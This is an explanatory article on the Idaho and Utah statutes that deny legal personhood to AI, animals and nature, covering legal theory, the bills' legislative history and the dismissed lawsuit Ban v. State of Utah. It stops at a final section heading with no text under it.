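# The Idaho and Utah laws that deny legal personhood to AI

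## What a legal person is, and why states began to rule on it

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed the first US state laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) withholds personhood from "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, lawmakers and rulemaking agencies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including AI, nonhuman animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather.

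Matthew Liebman, in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), calls such laws "nonpersonhood statutes". Liebman, who chairs the Justice for Animals Program at the University of San Francisco School of Law, opposes both laws, but he has written the fullest account of how they came about. AI is only one entry in each law's list of things denied personhood. The laws were mostly a response to campaigns on behalf of animals and nature, which are hard to understand without knowing what lawyers mean by a person.

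### Legal persons, human beings and moral status

A legal person is an entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties in its own name. A corporation, for example, can own buildings, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, and it remains the same legal person even if all its shareholders and employees are replaced. US courts have recognized that corporations have rights since at least an 1886 Supreme Court case, according to the Inside Climate News article *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*. Utah's general definition of "person" also includes partnerships, trusts and government agencies. Lawyers call human beings "natural persons" and other legal persons "artificial" or "juristic" persons.

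Legal systems have also denied legal personhood, in whole or in part, to some human beings. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki gives enslaved people and women as the central examples. Under the common-law doctrine of coverture, a married woman's legal status largely merged into her husband's.

Legal personhood is separate from moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, regardless of the law. A corporation is a legal person, but few people think that closing one down wrongs the corporation itself, as opposed to its workers or owners. Many people believe that cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog, though US courts do not count dogs as legal persons. The word "person" blurs the difference because philosophers also use it for beings with a central place in morality, sometimes without specifying which sense they mean.

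People disagree about how closely the law should follow morality here. Kurki borrows a distinction between legalists and realists from the legal scholar Ngaire Naffine. Legalists think the legal person is a device that the law constructs for its own purposes, so in principle almost anything could be one. Realists think the law should recognize a kind of being that exists independently of it. People who argue that elephants deserve personhood because of their minds are usually realists, and presumably so are people who argue that only human beings can be persons because of what human beings are.

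### Two theories of legal personhood

In the older and still dominant account, which Kurki calls the orthodox view, anything that holds legal rights or bears legal duties is a legal person. The American jurist John Chipman Gray gave this view its standard wording in 1909 and made clear that either rights or duties were enough. He even considered supernatural beings and inanimate things as candidates, since some past legal systems had given them rights or duties. The philosopher Richard Tur later described personhood as an "empty slot".

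Some courts have required a legal person to have duties as well as rights. In 2014 a New York appellate court refused to recognize a chimpanzee as a person on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Kurki points out that infants cannot bear legal responsibilities either, yet nobody doubts that they are legal persons.

The looser version, on which either rights or duties are enough, has a different problem. It includes too many beings or too few, depending on what a right is. If a right is an interest that somebody else has a legal duty to respect, animals already hold rights, because anticruelty laws protect their interest in not suffering. The orthodox theory then makes them legal persons, but judges don't treat them that way. If a right is instead a power to make choices that bind other people, infants have no rights, and the theory excludes them if they have no duties either.

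Kurki therefore proposes a bundle theory. Legal personhood, on this account, consists of many separate incidents of personhood, and an entity is a legal person when it has enough of them. Some are passive, in that the holder need not do anything to enjoy them. They include:

- strong protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity
- the capacity to own property, and not being property oneself
- standing, which is the requirement that a person who sues has a stake in the outcome that the court recognizes
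- the status of a victim in criminal law

The active incidents, such as making contracts without a representative or answering for a crime, require some understanding of the law. An infant has only the passive incidents, while a competent adult has both kinds. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for legal personhood. Enslaved people in the United States could be prosecuted as persons while the law treated them as property for most other purposes. Some US states now let an owner leave money in trust for a pet, which arguably gives the animal one significant incident, a form of ownership, without making it a person.

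The theory fits such cases better, though Kurki accepts that the orthodox view is easier to explain and draws a cleaner line. The difference matters for any statute that forbids "personhood". If a single right makes something a person, such a ban puts every legal right in question. But if personhood requires a large bundle, a legislature could grant several rights to a lake or a machine before anyone could say with confidence that it had become a person.

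### The campaign for nature

In the 1972 article *Should Trees Have Standing?*, the law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving enforceable legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. This was so far from existing law that Stone felt obliged to add that the proposal was serious. Justice William O. Douglas gave the idea some respectability by taking it up the same year in a dissent in the Supreme Court case *Sierra Club v. Morton*. Stone did not ask for nature to have every right that humans have. The proposal also did not depend on nature's moral status, and Stone thought the strongest argument for it was that it would benefit people.

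The rights of nature movement followed. It seeks court-enforceable rights for rivers, lakes, forests and ecosystems, usually through guardians who speak for the river or forest much as a guardian speaks for a child. Tamaqua Borough, a small town in Pennsylvania, passed the first such municipal ordinance in 2006, declaring that "natural communities and ecosystems" counted as persons. Ecuador wrote rights of nature into its constitution in 2008, and New Zealand has recognized the Whanganui River as a legal person. Liebman counts about fifty US municipalities, seven tribal nations and six countries that now have some kind of rights of nature provision. It is mostly unknown whether the American provisions would survive a legal challenge, though a federal court struck down an ordinance in Toledo, Ohio, in 2020.

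Some state legislatures had moved against legal rights for nature before Idaho acted. In 2020, while residents of Orange County, Florida, were campaigning for rights for the Wekiva and Econlockhatchee rivers, the state legislature passed a broad water-quality law. One provision barred local governments from granting legal rights to any plant, animal, body of water or other part of the natural environment. Orange County's voters approved a charter amendment recognizing the rivers' rights anyway, with 89 percent in favor. Inside Climate News reported in early 2024 that an appellate court had upheld a ruling blocking the amendment. In *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for the rights of nature, Madeleine Debele also places Ohio in this early group. Debele describes these measures as moves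 by states to stop localities from adopting rights-of-nature rules.

Lawyers call this preemption, which means that a higher level of government reserves a question for itself. Liebman does not count Florida's law as a nonpersonhood statute because it settles who may decide whether a river has rights, and the state can still decide that it does. Idaho and Utah instead passed statewide lists of what may not be a person, and those lists cover more than nature. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, identifies Idaho's law as the first in the country against AI personhood.

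### The campaign for animals

Animal lawyers began to argue in the early 1980s that animals should be legal persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has made the best-known attempts to persuade a court, filing petitions for habeas corpus on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. Habeas corpus lets a prisoner, or someone acting for the prisoner, make a jailer justify the detention before a judge. It suited the group's purpose because it protects one basic right, bodily liberty, and requires no new statute.

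In 2018 the group filed such a petition for Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for four decades. It argued that Happy was an autonomous and cognitively complex being, and therefore entitled to liberty, and it asked that she be moved to a sanctuary. It did not claim that the zoo had broken any animal-welfare law. Its experts swore that elephants have self-awareness, long-term memory and empathy, and hardly anyone in the case disagreed. That left a question of law, which New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided against Happy by five votes to two on June 14, 2022, as *The Sad Case of Happy the Elephant* (2022) recounts.

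Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, writing for the majority in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* (2022), held that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, which makes intelligence and autonomy irrelevant. She rejected corporations as a precedent because people act through them and they bear duties in exchange for their rights. Animals, she wrote, can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively". That phrase applies the test to the species rather than the individual, which avoids the objection that infants have rights but cannot bear duties. DiFiore also thought the practical consequences of extending habeas corpus to animals were too large for a court to decide on, since farming, medical research and even pet ownership would be open to challenge.

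In the same opinion, the court affirmed that animals are sentient beings and not the equivalent of "things", and that New York law requires people to treat them with dignity and respect. A court can evidently grant an animal considerable moral status and still deny that it is a legal person.

Judge Rowan Wilson, in dissent, thought the majority had asked the wrong question and should have asked whether this confinement was unjust. Wilson argued that a prisoner's lack of legal status had not always prevented release, since judges had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law classed as property. Judge Jenny Rivera also dissented, and in the extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Rivera too reasons from human beings who lacked full rights and responsibilities. The majority called the comparison "odious" and complained that neither dissenter had supplied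 a workable test for which species would qualify. That complaint has some merit, because Wilson would have had judges weigh the value of each confinement against the value of release.

DiFiore closed by directing the debate over animal protection to the legislature. Idaho's legislature had already passed its law, which the governor signed on March 31, 2022, more than two months before the decision in Happy's case. The outcome of that case therefore cannot have prompted the law, but the wider campaigns for personhood did. *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, an Associated Press report carried by East Idaho News, presented the bill as a way to prevent future attempts to protect animals and natural resources through personhood. Two years later, the sponsor of Utah's bill mentioned the New York elephant as an example.

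### Where AI stood

There had been nothing comparable for AI, such as a town ordinance or a habeas petition. Kurki wrote in 2023 that AI personhood was still mostly a theoretical idea, and in 2026 Liebman knew of no court anywhere that had recognized an AI as a legal person. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that an AI cannot be the author of a work under the Copyright Act, but that is a narrower question.

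The one supposed exception is a humanoid robot named Sophia. At a technology investment conference in October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made Sophia a citizen, which would imply legal personhood. The government has never released a document confirming the grant, and Liebman considers it a likely publicity stunt. The announcement drew disbelief, and also anger because Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to exercise many of their civil rights. Debele writes that Utah's bans on personhood for nature responded to an existing movement, whereas its ban on personhood for AI was "purely speculative".

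Scholars have debated legal personhood for AI since at least 1992, when the law professor Lawrence Solum published an article on it. Supporters usually give one of two arguments. The first is that an AI might become sentient, in which case its suffering would matter morally and it ought to have legal protection. The second is that when an autonomous system does harm that its makers neither intended nor foresaw, personhood would let the injured party hold the system itself liable.

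Only the argument from sentience concerns moral status. An AI that felt nothing could still be a legal person for purposes of liability, as a corporation is. Liebman notes that it would probably also need the right to own property, because otherwise it could not pay a judgment. Its makers might also use its personhood to escape liability themselves.

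## Idaho's 2022 law

Idaho's law has two sentences. The first denies personhood to four kinds of thing, and the second keeps that rule from harming cities, corporations and similar bodies. The state's official bill pages give the text, dates and votes. Liebman, who cites the recordings, is the main source for the hearings, though his criticism of the law goes further than his evidence at a couple of points.

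### The wording

The main section of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 720* (2022) begins "Notwithstanding any other provisions of law", a stock phrase that makes a new rule prevail over conflicting statutes. A later legislature could still repeal the rule or write an exception, and no state statute can override the federal constitution.

The law never defines personhood, so it is hard to tell which other statutes conflict with the ban. Idaho's anticruelty statutes, for instance, entitle animals to wholesome food, clean water and proper care. On the orthodox theory, having even one legal right makes an entity a legal person, so those statutes conflict with the ban. Nobody seems to have intended this conflict, and Liebman notes that the ban does not purport to repeal them.

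The law also leaves its four categories undefined. "Environmental elements" presumably covers rivers and forests, and also trees, since a living tree is neither an animal nor an inanimate object. The law gives no test for which software counts as "artificial intelligence." A robot is probably an inanimate object anyway, but a program running on many computers at once is not obviously an object, so listing AI separately may cover software that "inanimate objects" would not.

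These things "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The passive verb doesn't specify who is forbidden to grant it. It could be judges, county commissioners, the legislature itself or, most naturally, all of them. The word "granted" is also awkward, because an Idaho judge who accepted the kind of argument made for Happy the elephant could say that the court was recognizing a status the animal already had, not granting a new one. Most judges would probably think this too clever, given the law's obvious purpose, but Utah's later law avoids the problem by forbidding both granting and recognizing personhood.

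The Idaho Legislature's *Section 5-346* (2023) is in a chapter called "Parties to Actions", within the part of the code on civil lawsuits, but it has no words that limit it to lawsuits. Its location is weak evidence that it is a narrow rule about who can sue and be sued, because the chapter covers a mix of subjects. The neighboring sections, as listed on the legal reference site Justia, give immunity from lawsuits to people who help in emergencies and to volunteer ski patrollers.

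### The first bill and the saving clause

Tammy Nichols, a Republican state representative from Middleton, sponsored an earlier version, *House Bill 647* (2022), which the House received on February 16. The bill denied personhood to "animals" without specifying "nonhuman", so its literal wording included human beings. It also did nothing to protect the personhood of corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects.

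The House State Affairs Committee still recommended it on February 23. Two days later, when the bill came up for its final reading, the House sent it back to the committee by unanimous consent. HB 720 replaced it on March 1, adding the word "nonhuman" and a saving clause, which protects existing arrangements from the main rule. The official pages give no reason for the switch, but the two changes make the reason fairly clear, and Liebman draws the same conclusion.

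Under the saving clause, nothing in the section "revokes the status of legal person" of any municipality, organization, corporation or other entity "recognized by the laws of the state of Idaho as such" before July 1, 2022. The date could apply to kinds of entity, in which case the clause protects every corporation, old or new, because Idaho recognized corporations as legal persons long before 2022. Or it could apply to each entity separately, in which case a company founded on July 2, 2022 gets no protection.

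The grammar slightly favors the narrower reading, since a law can only revoke a status that something already has, but the consequences weigh heavily against it. Businesses formed in Idaho since the middle of 2022 would have to rely on the state's general rule that the word "person" includes a corporation, which the Legislative Services Office quotes in its *Legislation Drafting Manual*. If a corporation is an inanimate object, the "notwithstanding" phrase overrides that rule too, and all of those businesses would have a doubtful right to own property or sign contracts. Nichols told senators that the bill would not interfere with corporate personhood, and a court would very likely interpret the clause the same way.

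On either reading, the clause protects a company but not the software that might run it. Linda Halsey has argued in the Idaho Law Review that the ban on AI personhood conflicts with corporate personhood when AI runs the corporation.

### Passage and the emergency clause

According to the Idaho Legislature's page for HB 720, the House passed the bill 50–17 on March 3, with three members absent, and the Senate passed it 30–5 on March 23. Governor Brad Little signed it on March 31, and it took effect on July 1, 2022. The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Code § 5-346* (2026) has the same wording.

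The bill ends by declaring an emergency. Liebman sees this as part of an effort to exaggerate the danger, and writes that the clause sped up the law's effective date. Idaho's ordinary practice suggests otherwise. Under the *Constitution of the State of Idaho*, a new act takes effect no sooner than sixty days after the legislative session ends, unless it declares an emergency. Under a statute, the Idaho Legislature's *Statutes and resolutions*, it must also wait until July 1 if that is later, so Idaho laws normally take effect on July 1. When a session runs past early May, declaring an emergency keeps the sixty-day rule from pushing the date past July 1.

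In 2003 the session was still going at the end of April, and lawmakers passed the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 451* (2003), which declared an emergency to keep the July 1 date for that year's acts. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1220* (2021) proposed adding the sentence in HB 720, with only the year changed, to dozens of acts on subjects such as snowmobile fees, notaries and alcohol. Other bills from 2022 declare an emergency in the same way, including the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1397* (2022) on temporary agency rules.

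The Arbiter's *Idaho, the State of Emergency* (2026), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, criticized the habit of attaching emergency clauses to bills. It counted them in all but four of the 110 bills proposed by January 30 of that year, mostly to set a July 1 effective date. According to the drafting manual, a bill meant to take effect on July 1 needs no special clause. The clause in HB 720 at most guarded against a delay if the session ran long, and it is not evidence that legislators were alarmed about personhood.

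### What Nichols wanted

Nichols's main concern was the use of land and animals. At the first hearing, she warned that groups were using personhood to block the use of natural resources. She later told the Senate State Affairs Committee that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared personhood for animals would undermine its business. She described "a great push" to give farm animals human rights or personhood, and said the bill would protect "Idaho values and the Idaho way of life" along with the state's resources and farming.

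Nichols also objected on principle, because she thought that giving rights to animals, nature or AI would make them "co-equal" with human beings and so devalue the rights people already have. When the committee agreed to introduce the first bill, East Idaho News quoted her as saying, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." Liebman replies that advocates of nonhuman personhood do not ask for identical rights, which is true of the writers he cites, including Stone. But a person could accept that and still think that any right for a river takes something away from the people who use it.

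When asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans, Nichols said no and called the bill "proactive". She could have pointed to cases elsewhere, such as the Toledo ordinance, which voters passed in 2019 to let residents sue polluters on Lake Erie's behalf.

Parrish Miller's (2022) analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, *House Bill 720 — Personhood, animals, objects*, made a more legal argument. Miller wrote that property rights include the right "to own and control animals, natural resources and technology". The law does not normally allow one person to own another, so if a cow became a person, the farmer's ownership would be in doubt. Miller pointed to the Nonhuman Rights Project's lawsuits and to an essay in which two Rutgers law professors imagined a just world without pets, zoos or herds. The argument is sound, but only for forms of personhood that include freedom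 from being owned. A legislature could, for example, let a guardian sue on behalf of a lake without affecting anyone's title to the land around it.

Miller also described the bill as reserving personhood "exclusively to human beings", which the saving clause contradicts. Senator Michelle Stennett raised this problem in the Senate committee. She said that the law already treats corporations as persons although they are not human, and that it seemed "not consistent" to refuse the same status to everything else. Nichols answered that the bill would leave corporate personhood alone, but did not give a reason for treating corporations differently, which Stennett had asked for. Chief Judge DiFiore gave one in Happy's case that June: people act through corporations, which also bear duties. Stennett repeated her objection on the Senate floor and was one of the five who voted no.

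The bill's supporters mostly warned of absurd results. Senator Lee Heider, who presented the bill, said that without it a person might face arrest for chopping down a tree, or might kick a cat and be arrested as if they had kicked a human. Idaho's anticruelty law already protects cats without making them legal persons.

### The three examples

Nichols gave the House committee three examples of personhood gone wrong. Liebman checked each of them.

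The first was a tree which, in Nichols's telling, had received "personhood status" and now owned a dead man's house and everything around it. The tree was an oak in Athens, Georgia, known as the tree that owns itself. According to local lore, a Colonel W. H. Jackson recorded a deed in 1832 that gave the tree ownership of itself and the land within eight feet of it. The story does not include a house, and no judge has ruled on the tree's status. The local newspaper first mentioned the story in 1890, and some people doubt that the deed existed. The original oak blew down in 1942. A garden club grew a replacement from one of its acorns, and the town cares for the new tree as though the deed were valid.

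Nichols's second example had more basis in fact. She said an orangutan had come to Florida from a country that had made it a person, under an agreement that its personhood "would follow it into our country". The orangutan was Sandra, who had lived in an Argentine zoo since 1994. An animal rights group filed a habeas corpus petition for her in 2014, and an Argentine administrative court declared her a nonhuman person. An appellate court vacated that part of the decision, but Sandra still went to a sanctuary in Wauchula, Florida. Liebman found no agreement about her status and doubts that anyone could have made a binding one. Her personhood has not been an issue since she arrived. HB 720 does not clearly cover the situation Nichols described, because it forbids granting personhood in Idaho and does not mention personhood granted elsewhere.

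The remaining example was the only one about AI. Nichols told the committee that Texas had wanted to open a brothel staffed by robots, and that "they were getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots". In 2018 a Canadian company, KinkySdollS, did announce plans for a robot brothel in Houston. The city council voted unanimously to prohibit such businesses, Harris County acted to keep the brothel from opening outside the city limits, and the company gave up. Liebman found no sign that anyone involved had mentioned rights or personhood for the robots. The company had good reason not to want such rights, since it would have had to pay the robots wages and get their consent. The city didn't need them either, because it could ban the business directly.

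The evidence does not support Liebman's accusation that the bills' sponsors "fabricated" scenarios, at least for Nichols. All three of her examples started from a real place, animal or business, and she may have been repeating garbled versions she had heard. They were still wrong on the points that mattered. Nichols gave the orangutan and the brothel as examples when a colleague asked what harm personhood had done in other states, but neither case involved any such harm.

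Little else in Liebman's account of the Idaho debate concerns AI. Nichols included it in lists alongside water and trees. Senator Grant Burgoyne, who voted for the bill, called personhood for AI, animals and objects "a little too 'woke'". Senator James Patrick said the law should not class machines with human beings: "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." Nobody Liebman quotes addressed either of scholars' usual arguments for AI personhood, which are based on sentience and liability. The governor signed the bill eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

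## Utah's 2024 law and the lawsuit against it

Utah's law, House Bill 249, is longer than Idaho's and more carefully drafted. It defines legal personhood and names the public bodies that may not confer it. But it leaves unclear how many rights an animal, a lake or a machine can have before the ban applies. Plaintiffs raised that question in a lawsuit in 2025, and a judge dismissed the case without answering it.

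### The wording

Representative Walt Brooks, a Republican from St. George, sponsored the Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024). The bill's two sections were numbered 63G-31-101 and 102, and the papers in the later lawsuit use those numbers, but the sections are now 63G-32-101 and 102 in the Utah Code. The bill's wording hardly changed between introduction and enactment.

The main rule forbids any "governmental entity" to grant or recognize legal personhood in eleven categories: artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, nonhuman animals and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Domains are the broadest groups in biological classification, so the last category covers fungi, bacteria and every other nonhuman organism not already listed.

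The law defines several of these terms. A body of water can be natural or man-made, still or flowing, so the term includes reservoirs and swimming pools as well as lakes. A human being is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Neither Utah's law nor Idaho's defines artificial intelligence.

Unlike Idaho's ban, Utah's specifies whom it binds: courts, the Legislature, the legislative bodies of local governments, and any other state or local body with the power to decide cases or make rules. It puts no duty on private citizens or companies and has no penalty or enforcement provision. Inside Climate News points out that it also does not apply on the Navajo Nation's tribal lands unless Congress provides for that. In 2002 the Navajo Nation formally recognized that animals, plants and the rest of creation "have rights and freedom to exist".

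The law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" or of "a person other than an individual" under Utah law. The first phrase refers to human beings and the second to artificial persons such as corporations. Liebman concludes that the law denies both kinds of status to animals, nature and AI. An AI therefore cannot become a legal person in Utah on the ground that it resembles a company more than a human being.

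Unlike Idaho's law, Utah's has no saving clause for corporations. If a corporation is an inanimate object, the wording of the ban covers it, and the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, which opened the lawsuit, described corporate personhood as "now in doubt". Brooks told Inside Climate News that only human beings should have personhood, but would not say whether corporations should lose theirs.

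The doubt is slight, though. The definition refers to persons "other than an individual under the laws of this state", which makes sense only if such persons exist, and corporations are the most familiar example. When the state later defended the law, the Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* described personhood as belonging to humans and to other entities that the law explicitly recognizes, and a court would almost certainly agree.

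### Brooks's case for the bill

Brooks told a House committee on January 23, 2024, that a constituent had given him the idea. "I honestly just laughed," he said, because it seemed silly to need a law identifying what a person is. Then he looked up personhood online and found that "attorneys and environmentalists" were "arming themselves" with it. He called personhood a "weapon" and said using it was "just not appropriate".

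His examples were a river in Brazil, Happy the elephant, and dairy cows, whose insemination without consent he said would count as sexual harassment. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that a Brazilian town had used legal personhood to keep a river flowing to Indigenous communities. That case and Happy's were real, so Liebman's charge that the sponsors fabricated scenarios does not apply to them.

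Brooks wrongly told a Senate committee in February that people who wanted Happy the elephant out of the zoo "want to call it a 'human being'". The Nonhuman Rights Project had never claimed that Happy was human.

He also wanted a clear definition. "A person is a person, and a tree is not," he said on the House floor. He compared the question to recent disputes over what a man or a woman is, and said Utah should "get ahead of" a similar argument about persons. He told the Senate committee that the bill "identifies personhood as a human being. And that's it." However, the bill lists things that cannot legally be persons, and its definition of personhood allows for persons who are not human.

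Some of the bill's supporters cared mostly about human uniqueness. Karen Andrews, one of Brooks's constituents, called the bill "a critical guardrail" and feared that extending the word "person" to lakes and rodents would "change what humanity is". Maryann Christensen, a conservative activist, wanted people to see themselves as nature's "stewards" and not its "equals". These claims are about moral status, which a change in who can sue or own property would not necessarily affect.

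None of the people Liebman quotes from the Utah hearings and debates, on either side, mentioned AI. AI is first on the law's list of things barred from legal personhood, but the arguments were about rivers, lakes, elephants and cows. The drafters may simply have taken it from Idaho's list.

### The Great Salt Lake

Utah had an active campaign for the rights of nature, whereas Nichols had conceded that Idaho had none. The Great Salt Lake is drying up because of climate change, development and farming, and its exposed bed releases dust and arsenic into the air that nearby communities breathe. Campaigners had proposed a law recognizing the lake's right to exist and to hold enough water for a healthy ecosystem, with an adviser or advisory body to speak for it.

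Six residents spoke against HB 249 at the House hearing. Nan Seymour, of the group Save Our Great Salt Lake, said the lake had "an inherent right to live, flourish, and be replenished", and that the bill blocked a "globally proven path" to restoring it. "Proven" is too strong, because oil production and other extraction have continued even in Ecuador, which has the most developed case law on the rights of nature. Ecuador's Constitutional Court has, however, made mining companies carry out detailed studies before operating in ecologically sensitive areas. John Meier, another resident, told the Senate committee, more modestly, that personhood would let someone represent the lake's interests in court, as corporations can already do for theirs.

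Sadie Braddock, a master's student, told the House committee about a statewide survey that Utah State University had started. In it, 60 percent of Utahns somewhat or strongly supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake. But the question was about the lake, and a person could favor legal rights for it while opposing personhood for elephants or software.

The bill's defenders mostly answered that personhood was the wrong approach. Representative Norm Thurston said the law already had ways to protect animals and that giving them a person's rights would create "a whole morass of problems", such as guardianship. Senator Michael Kennedy asked how anyone would give a cow a driver's license or the right to vote.

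Kennedy also said the Legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "proliferate" and "be functional" without giving it "rights to be a person". Brooks had made a similar argument in the House, saying that lawmakers could "enhance the rights of other entities like a lake or stream" and had done so before. If they were right, the campaigners could still get much of what they wanted without legal personhood for the lake. But they would also need someone with the power to enforce the lake's rights in court, and that would start to resemble the legal status that the bill forbids.

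The House passed the bill 58–11 on January 30, and the Senate passed it 19–6 on February 15, along party lines and without debate. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked Governor Spencer Cox to veto it. Cox signed the bill on March 20, 2024, according to Liebman, though both sides in the lawsuit give the date as March 21. The law took effect on May 1.

### Any right, all rights or enough of them

Kennedy's remark exposes the main ambiguity in the law. The statute defines personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of a person, without specifying whether that means any of them, all of them or some number in between. When the Nonhuman Rights Project (2024) announced that it planned to sue, it described the definition as covering "any legal rights or legal duties", but the word "any" is not in the statute. Liebman argues that all three readings fail.

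If the law forbids even one right, it may conflict with protections Utah already gives animals. Utah lets people leave money in trust for a pet, and the trustee may not spend it on anything else. The trustee of a trust holds legal title, while the beneficiary holds equitable title, the right to benefit from the property, so Liebman concludes that the pet is in a sense an owner. Utah's animal cruelty laws also require food, water, care and shelter for some animals, and forbid torturing them or killing them without legal justification. If these protections count as rights, the new law conflicts with all of them, much as Idaho's ban conflicts with that state's cruelty laws. Neither state's law repeals the existing protections.

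A defender of the law could reply that pet trusts and cruelty laws only impose duties on people. A judge can stop a trustee from stealing money held for a dog without deciding whether the dog is a person. This reply reconciles those laws with the ban, but it also makes the ban easy to avoid, because the Legislature could protect the lake by imposing duties on everyone who takes water from it, without mentioning the lake's rights.

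If the law forbids only the complete set of rights and obligations, it forbids very little, since hardly anyone wants cows to have every human right, including the vote. A human being can also be a legal person without the complete set. Utah children under five, for example, cannot be liable for negligence. Under this reading, the second half of the definition has a little more effect, because a corporation has fewer rights than a human being, and campaigners might well want a lake to have most of a corporation's rights. But corporations, trusts and government agencies do not all have the same rights and obligations, so it is unclear which complete set a judge should use.

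The remaining possibility is that the law forbids giving something enough rights to make it a person. This reading resembles Kurki's bundle theory and fits what Brooks and Kennedy said about the lake. Liebman objects that it makes the law "hopelessly vague", because the text does not specify which rights, or how many, are enough. He asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not a right to own property, and whether a city could tax an AI as long as it gave the AI no rights.

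"Hopelessly" is an exaggeration, because courts often apply standards that have no exact threshold, and a lake that could own property, make contracts and sue through a guardian would clearly meet this one. This is probably the best of the three readings, because it leaves existing statutes alone and still gives the ban some effect. But it gives little guidance in close cases, and a city council that wanted to give a river one or two rights could not be sure the law allowed it.

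The state's lawyers told the court that the law "does not strip away existing rights". If a court agreed, pet trusts and the cruelty laws would be safe, but it would still be unclear how many new rights the Legislature, a city or a judge could add. The same brief listed an animal's right to make contracts and its right to vote among the things the law could validly prevent. Each of these is a single right, which favors the strictest reading.

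### Ban v. State of Utah

Joel Ban, a Salt Lake City lawyer, and the Nonhuman Rights Project sued the state, Governor Cox and Attorney General Derek Brown on January 29, 2025, in the state trial court for Salt Lake County. They asked the court to declare that the law violated Utah's constitution. The suit was a facial challenge, which claims that a law is unconstitutional in every application. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to grant rights to any animal, as Davis (2025) explained on the group's behalf in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*.

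The complaint made four claims:

- **Separation of powers.** Judges develop the common law case by case, and the plaintiffs argued that deciding who can hold rights under it is part of a court's core work. The Legislature had taken that work over.
- **Irrevocable grants.** Utah's constitution forbids laws "granting irrevocably any franchise, privilege or immunity". The plaintiffs said HB 249 ruled out nonhuman personhood "for all time", even though artificial general intelligence might be "only decades away, if that".
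- **Open courts.** The constitution promises "every person" a remedy for injury. The plaintiffs argued that a pet with a trust is a person, because only persons can be beneficiaries, and that the law had removed the pet's means of enforcing the trust.
- **Judicial function.** By ruling out personhood in advance, the Legislature had in effect decided future cases itself.

The claim about pet trusts depended on the strictest reading of the law, so the country's best-known advocates of animal personhood were arguing that Utah had taken rights away from pets, while the state denied it.

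The state moved to dismiss the case on March 21, 2025, first challenging the plaintiffs' standing. The plaintiffs had not tried to show that the law injured them personally, and relied instead on a Utah doctrine that let a suitable party raise an issue of great public importance. The state replied that other people had a stronger interest, such as a relative contesting a will that left money to a pet, and that there was "no public clamor" for animals to have human rights. It also cited a new statute, Senate Bill 203, which would require plaintiffs in private lawsuits to show that they had been personally injured, starting May 7.

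The Nonhuman Rights Project's April 4 response, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)*, was somewhat persuasive. It cited a 2006 decision in which the Utah Supreme Court required only *an* appropriate party, not the most appropriate one. It also argued that SB 203 did not apply to a lawsuit filed before the law took effect, or to a constitutional challenge of this kind.

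The state had the stronger argument about the common law. In a 2019 case about public access to streams, the Utah Supreme Court held that the Legislature may revise or even reverse the courts' common-law decisions. The plaintiffs conceded that this power is broad but argued that the Legislature cannot use it to close off a whole area of law before a court has considered it. That distinction is real, but most of the cases they cited concerned other issues, such as a law that let a state agency block malpractice suits.

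The claim about irrevocable grants was the weakest. HB 249 forbids the Legislature itself to grant personhood, and the plaintiffs read this as binding every future Legislature. The state answered that nothing in the law prevents lawmakers from amending or repealing it. The plaintiffs' own sources support the state on this point. The plaintiffs quoted a former Utah chief justice, who explained that a legislature cannot pass laws its successors cannot repeal, and a recent case that includes repeal among the ordinary legislative powers.

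The part of the ban that covers the Legislature therefore has little legal force. If lawmakers want to make the Great Salt Lake or an AI a legal person, they can pass a statute that creates an exception. Courts, agencies and local governments, however, must follow the ban unless the Legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.

The court dismissed the case on May 8, 2025. Liebman, citing the order, reports that it did so on grounds of justiciability, meaning that a court could not properly decide the dispute. The justiciability grounds the state had raised included standing and the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain policy choices to the elected branches. Liebman doesn't specify which persuaded the judge. The dismissal came one day after SB 203 took effect, which may be a coincidence.

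The state won, but whichever ground the court relied on, it did not decide whether HB 249 is constitutional or what the law forbids. Someone with a direct stake, such as a party to a dispute over a pet trust, could still make the same arguments.

There is no sign of an appeal. Liebman's 2026 article mentions none. In an email to supporters at the end of 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project listed the filing of the Utah lawsuit among the year's work but did not mention the dismissal or any further step. The same email did describe an appeal in progress in another case, about seven chimpanzees in Michigan.

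## How the two laws are used in arguments about AI

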